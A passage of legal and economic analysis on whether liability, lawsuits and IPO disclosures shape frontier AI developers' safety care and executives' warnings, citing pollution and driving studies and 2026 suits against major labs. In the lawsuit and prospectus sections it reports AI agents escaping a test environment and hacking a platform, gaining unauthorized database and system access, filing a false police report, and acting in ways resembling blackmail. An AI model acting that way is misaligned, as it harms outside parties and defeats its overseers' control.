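### Companies that fear going broke more than being sued

A company can fail commercially long before anyone sues it. In a 2017 model, which Trout summarizes, the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric examined how this affects the care taken by companies in financial trouble. A company that fails loses its future profits as well as its current assets, so it has a strong reason to survive. If lawsuits are the main threat, it may take even more care than a company with unlimited money would. If poor sales are the main threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would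 lead us to expect.

Suppose spending $10 million on safety would cut a startup's chance of a ruinous lawsuit from 1% to 0.5% but raise its chance of running out of money from 20% to 25%. If the startup wants to survive, it won't spend the money. A profitable company might get the same reduction in legal risk while its chance of running out of money rose only from 1% to 1.1%, so it would spend the money.

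Studies of pollution fit this pattern. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed about 350 American companies that went bankrupt. Their rate of water pollution beyond legal limits rose 50% as bankruptcy approached, and their compliance returned to its earlier level once they had filed. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that companies have more spills in years when their cash flow is low and in the years that follow. Spills also rose after events that hurt companies' finances and fell after events that improved them.

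Trout wrote in 2025 that many AI startups fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear a rare lawsuit. That no longer describes every developer equally well. Anthropic now has far more cash than it needs to survive a bad year, so a huge judgment may be one of the few things that could ruin it. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, so commercial failure is a more realistic threat to it. Added liability might therefore affect Anthropic more than OpenAI, although Anthropic already seems more cautious.

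This is a serious objection to relying on liability, but it doesn't support premise 4. In the model, the fear of bankruptcy outweighs the fear of lawsuits because safety spending makes bankruptcy more likely. The pollution studies also suggest that financial pressure can change how careful a company is, even when its managers and their families may live near the water.

Trout's thought experiment comes closer to premise 4. He asks whether Altman and Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't, and he may well be right about their general conduct. But a company still owns the money it keeps in reserve, whereas it would lose the money it paid in a judgment. Trout's question is also too broad to show whether one of their companies would test a particular model for another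 month.

### Ball's case against tort law

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort law is a poor way to govern the development of frontier AI. He objects mainly to suing developers for what their customers do. If someone uses a telephone to commit fraud, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball expects AI to be at least as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity, and to have a wider range of uses. A developer is usually liable only for harm it could reasonably foresee, but when the product is as general as intelligence, almost any harm is foreseeable.

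He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything the drinkers ever did, nobody would sell the water for long. The comparison works better for ordinary crimes than for catastrophic ones, because developers can and do train models to refuse requests for help building biological weapons, while the spring's owner can't sell water that makes drinkers clever but unable to build them.

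Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. He writes that if Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. If he is right, a developer would sometimes pay for harm caused by other companies' carelessness, and its own precautions would protect it less.

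His other objections concern the courts. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, juries award very different amounts for similar injuries, and only about half of the money reaches the victims. Weil told Filan that variation between juries doesn't undermine deterrence as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because deterrence depends on what a company expects to pay on average. That may hold for a company that faces many lawsuits, but one that expects only a single enormous case can't count on the errors averaging out.

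Ball accepts liability for some accidents. For example, he thinks OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people online. For misuse, he would let government-licensed private bodies certify developers that meet high safety standards, and protect those developers from lawsuits unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. That proposal relies on developers caring about liability, since their main reason to join is protection from it. Ball also warns that a single bad ruling could set American AI development back by more than a month. If he is right, lawsuits can affect the pace of scaling, for better or worse, and the irrelevance argument is wrong about that.

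### Evidence from drivers

Drivers provide a rough test of premise 4, because a careless driver already risks death. If a large personal danger made smaller costs irrelevant, changes in accident law would not affect how people drive.

Several American states adopted no-fault insurance laws in the 1970s. Under these laws, drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries, and drivers can usually sue each other only over serious injuries, so careless drivers face fewer lawsuits. Many states also made car insurance compulsory, at different times, which let economists compare road deaths before and after.

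Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia published one such comparison in 2004, covering all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They found that no-fault laws increased road deaths by several percent. Because the compulsory insurance laws led more drivers to buy insurance, they could also estimate the effect of insurance itself, and they found that more insurance led to more deaths. Trout cites the study as strong evidence of moral hazard. If the results are right, people who were already risking their lives drove less carefully when their financial risk fell.

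In 2001, by contrast, David Loughran of the RAND Corporation compared states that adopted no-fault laws with states that kept ordinary liability rules, and found no significant effect on fatal accidents, accidents in general or measures of careless driving. The disagreement is hard to resolve because most of the no-fault laws came within a few years of the 1973 oil crisis and the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which also affected road deaths. Even if Loughran is right, the laws may have had little effect because insurers pay most damages anyway, so what careless drivers expected to lose hardly changed.

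A more recent study that Trout cites, by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, concerns drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer while they were monitored. The discount was tiny compared with the value of their lives, yet it seems to have made them more careful when the danger of a crash had not. These drivers had volunteered, so others might respond less.

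The analogy between drivers and AI leaders is loose. Most drivers rarely think about dying in a crash, while some AI leaders talk about catastrophe in interviews. Drivers also have no reason to think that someone else will cause their accident if they slow down, so these studies can't test whether liability overcomes the counterfactual discount. A company with lawyers and accountants probably responds to expected costs more consistently than a commuter does. But insurers can monitor how a driver brakes, and they may find an AI developer much harder to monitor. Without good monitoring, compulsory insurance might make AI developers less careful, as Cohen and Dehejia found it did with drivers.

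## How the statements are used in court, and how that affects what leaders say

If an AI model injures people, the victims' lawyers can play the jury a recording of the chief executive's warnings about catastrophe. The rule against hearsay keeps many out-of-court statements away from juries, but it doesn't stop plaintiffs from using a defendant's own words, and a chief executive discussing the company's business normally speaks for the company. In the fall of 2026, plaintiffs relied on AI leaders' statements in two lawsuits, one accusing the companies of refusing to stop and the other accusing them of agreeing to slow down.

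### What a warning could prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the kind of harm that happened. If his company's model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, Amodei could hardly say that nobody could have expected it, because he told U.S. senators in July 2023 that AI could make such attacks possible. Neither could the others who signed the June 2026 letter on biological weapons. The plaintiff can show that the harm was foreseeable by proving that the leader had named the same kind of harm and thought it worth guarding against, even if the leader never put a percentage on it.

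Manufacturers must also warn people about dangers they know of or should know of. If courts treat AI models as products, which isn't settled, developers will have the same duty. A useful warning tells people how to avoid the danger, like a ladder label against standing on the top step. An AI company could argue that no industry has ever warned the public so loudly, but telling an interviewer that AI might end civilization doesn't help a hospital decide whether to let a model order drugs. And someone who dies of an engineered disease may never have used AI. The interviews could therefore prove that the company knew about the danger, but not that it warned people adequately.

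A leader's stated odds of catastrophe probably matter most for punitive damages, which usually require at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant knew about a serious risk and took it without a good enough reason. California's statute requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a corporate defendant, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent had that state of mind. This is often difficult because bad news tends not to reach senior staff, but it is easier when the chief executive has described the danger in public.

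### Why odds about AI are weak proof about a model

A developer would argue that a leader's guess about AI as a whole is not knowledge of a defect in one model. It might also ask the judge to keep the estimate from the jury, since judges can exclude evidence that is far more likely to prejudice jurors than to inform them. An estimated 25% chance of catastrophe would be a good candidate for exclusion in a trial about a model that leaked bank records.

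The evidence in the Ford Pinto case was stronger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a car that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers knew of inexpensive fixes. A statement by Ford's president that cars would go on killing tens of thousands of Americans a year would have been correct, but it would have proved almost nothing about the Pinto.

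Less dramatic statements can therefore do a developer more damage. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also called its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around them. These statements would be more useful than the 25% estimate to a victim of such a weapon who sued, because they concern Anthropic's own models.

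Amodei's rejection of the dice comparison could hurt him in the same way. If the danger depends on a developer's safeguards, as he argues, more care could have prevented the harm, which is close to what a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove. Other remarks would help the defense, such as Hubinger's statement that the risk from current models was low.

### The suit to halt frontier development

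On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, a unit of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they challenge: developing AI that improves itself, developing AI at or above human level, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

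The plaintiffs argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or property of a whole community. To sue under the statute, they must also have lost money or property themselves. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may survive.

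The plaintiffs quote the people they are suing as evidence of the danger, and write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon," a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity," Zuckerberg's remark about making sure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us," and Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies.

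Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Altman spoke before OpenAI existed, and Musk spoke in 2014, nine years before he incorporated his AI company, so neither was speaking for the company that is now a defendant. Of the five warnings above, only Amodei's includes a number, although the plaintiffs write that the companies put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation.

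The plaintiffs cite incidents as well as the leaders' statements. They begin with one in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. They add that agents from the companies they are suing gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. These are still allegations, but unlike the leaders' odds, they are about particular systems.

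The odds are more relevant here than in an ordinary injury case because a judge deciding whether to forbid something has to consider how likely it is to cause harm. The plaintiffs have also sued most of the leading American developers at once, and world-level risk is much more relevant when the defendants together create a large part of it. A defendant would find it awkward to argue that the others would build the same thing anyway, since the order would stop them too. It could still argue that developers in China would build it.

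The plaintiffs are seeking an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. They are not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs couldn't get under this statute anyway, though they can sometimes recover money that a defendant took from them. An order to stop also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a court can issue it before anyone is hurt and enforce it with penalties for contempt, whether or not the company could pay for a catastrophe. The irrelevance argument, which compares the leaders' fear with damages, doesn't apply to such an order.

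Shutting down frontier development is a lot to ask of a state judge, and the companies will presumably argue that the decision belongs to Congress and that a consumer protection statute is the wrong tool for it. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and none of the defendants had filed a response.

State governments have brought related cases against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. Tuoi Tre News reports that after Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and wanted policies that "apply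 to the entire AI industry." The request may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with an embarrassing security failure that month.

### The suit over slowing down

The antitrust suit came first, on September 18. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

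Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from independently making the same decision. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of an agreement, and they point to public statements. They argue that the coordination largely took place on September 12, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed his proposals (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that AI company employees signed that summer.

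Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from making a deal. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't get past the first stage of an antitrust case just by showing that competitors behaved alike. Amodei had also written that the government should mediate such talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and people forming a secret cartel don't usually call for government involvement. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers would take even a weak case seriously.

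The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Existing law also generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between technology companies control its safety.

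Together, the two suits put a leader who fears AI in a difficult position. If he warns about AI and keeps building, the nonprofits will quote the warning to prove that he knew of the danger. If he says he would slow down alongside his rivals, subscribers will quote that to prove a conspiracy. The legally safe choices are to slow down alone, which the leaders say competition prevents, or to say less.

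### What a company risks in a prospectus

A company selling shares to the public doesn't have that choice. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or leaves out one it needed to include. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and the executives who sign the document can be personally liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

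The damages are roughly how far the share price has fallen below the offering price. If the shares that Anthropic sold at $83 were worth $53 when investors sued, and the company couldn't show that something else had caused the drop, it could owe up to $30 a share, or about $29 billion.

A fact counts as important if a reasonable investor would care about it. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that importance depends on both the event's probability and its size. A 1% chance of an event that wipes out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion. Anthropic would have taken a considerable legal risk if it had not told investors about the possibility of catastrophe.

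Its lawyers had little precedent for such a warning. In September, The State of AI wrote that securities lawyers could reasonably call a line about human extinction "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error." Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a satirical draft in which management considered the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission."

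Anthropic was more careful in the actual sentence, writing that "concerns have been raised," inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The sentence contains no probability, and press coverage doesn't quote one from elsewhere in the filing. Nolan had to take the 10% to 25% figure from Amodei's earlier remarks.

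| | Amodei, on stage, 2025 | Hubinger, on X, 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view | His own | His own | Unnamed people inside and outside the company |
| Event | Things go "really, really badly" | AI kills all humans | Catastrophic or existential risks |
| Odds | 25% | More than 10% | None |
| Deadline | None | Ten years | None |
| Condition | None | None | If safeguards are inadequate |

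Leaving the number out of the prospectus is probably safer legally, because there is then no figure for internal estimates to contradict. If the prospectus had put the risk at 5% and an internal email had put it at 25%, investors could have used the email to show that management didn't believe its own filing. Anthropic could also say that Amodei's estimate is an opinion and that investors could already read it in the news.

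A lawsuit over the prospectus would more likely follow a disaster short of human extinction, such as a model breaking into a bank. Anthropic's shares would fall, and investors would claim that the company had hidden how often its safeguards failed.

### Candor or boilerplate

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls the company's IPO filing "an unusually candid warning." In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), investment strategist Brian Mulberry says companies going public have to set out their risks "in a very clear way." On this reading, Anthropic disclosed its risks honestly because it could have been sued if it hadn't.

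The other reading is that companies warn about everything, because adding a paragraph is easy and may protect them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list had 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't expected to cause a catastrophe, had a list of about 50,400 words.

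Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the danger. He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he concludes that the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. For instance, Anthropic warns that a disaster caused by a competitor's AI could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt its own business. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so even a completely honest one could leave out most of what a leader fears.

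Boilerplate is language that any company in the same position would use. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to warn investors in such existential terms. If that is right, SpaceX sold its shares without a comparable warning, even though it owns a frontier developer and its chief executive has put the danger as high as 20%. Anthropic's sentence on extinction is therefore not boilerplate, and including it was at least partly the company's choice.

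The filing is also more concrete about things that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail. Anthropic could describe extinction in conditional terms, but it had less freedom to be vague about these events, because courts sometimes treat a warning that something "could" happen as misleading if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue on this theory over Alphabet's warnings of possible security problems, which hadn't revealed that a bug had exposed users' data.

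Both readings are partly right. Companies seem to have been candid about past incidents because they could be penalized otherwise. The line about humanity is unusual enough to mean something, but a company could have signed it whether it put the risk at 25% or 0.1%.

### How lawsuits could change what leaders say

Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation." The company also expects that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

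The first warning came true within three weeks. On November 10, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus that repeated its doubts about whether insurers could cover an AI catastrophe. It had written that passage to protect itself from investors. Two days later, the nonprofits, which want to shut the company down, quoted the passage in their complaint as evidence of how dangerous the company's work is.

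Lawmakers know that people may avoid doing something if it can be used against them in court. Under federal rules, a plaintiff can't prove negligence by showing that the defendant made a product safer after an accident, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Many states similarly limit the use of doctors' apologies to patients as evidence. No such rule covers an executive who publicly worries about a product before it hurts anyone. Creating one would encourage frankness, but it would also take away some of the victims' best evidence.

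Some kinds of liability discourage leaders from warning about danger more than others. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so a warning adds little to what it owes. Punitive damages depend on what its leaders knew, which gives them a reason to keep quiet and perhaps to avoid looking too closely. Weil's proposal to award near-miss damages without requiring malice would partly remove that reason. Ordinary negligence discourages warnings less than punitive damages do but more than strict liability does, because a company is also responsible for what it should have known.

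If the legal risk grows, a leader's silence will become harder to interpret. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is seriously worried. The table shows how a public warning or silence should change that estimate, using invented figures for how often worried and unworried leaders speak up.

| Legal risk of speaking | Worried leaders who warn | Unworried leaders who warn | Chance of worry after a warning | Chance of worry after silence |
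|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| High | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Silence is fairly good evidence that a leader isn't worried when speaking carries little risk. But legal risk keeps most worried leaders quiet too, so silence then lowers the estimated chance that a leader is worried only from 50% to 45%. A warning becomes better evidence of worry, because hardly anyone would take the legal risk without meaning it. Softer words should count for little in either direction, because a lawyer may have chosen them.

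Legal advice may already have shaped Amodei's mild answer to Anderson Cooper in September 2026, since securities law restricts what executives can say to promote a company before an offering.

So far the lawsuits haven't silenced him. On November 30, less than three weeks after the nonprofits quoted him in court, he published an essay conceding that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field. A plaintiff could use that concession. He also has reasons to keep talking. One of Semafor's mock risk factors is that employees might leave if the company stopped letting them frighten the public on social media, and a company that recruits worried researchers would have to take that risk seriously.

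A better test of whether the law affects what leaders say would come if a judge let a jury hear a leader's p(doom), or if a jury awarded punitive damages partly because of one. If leaders then stopped giving odds in public but sounded as worried as before in private messages, the law would be the likely cause. The evidence would be even stronger if they kept discussing the dangers of AI in general but stopped talking about their own models, because statements about their own models hurt them most in court.

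If a leader stopped giving odds of catastrophe in interviews on a lawyer's advice, that would show that liability affects at least what he says, contrary to the irrelevance argument. But he might still never hold back a model, because that can cost a company billions, while leaving out a sentence costs almost nothing.
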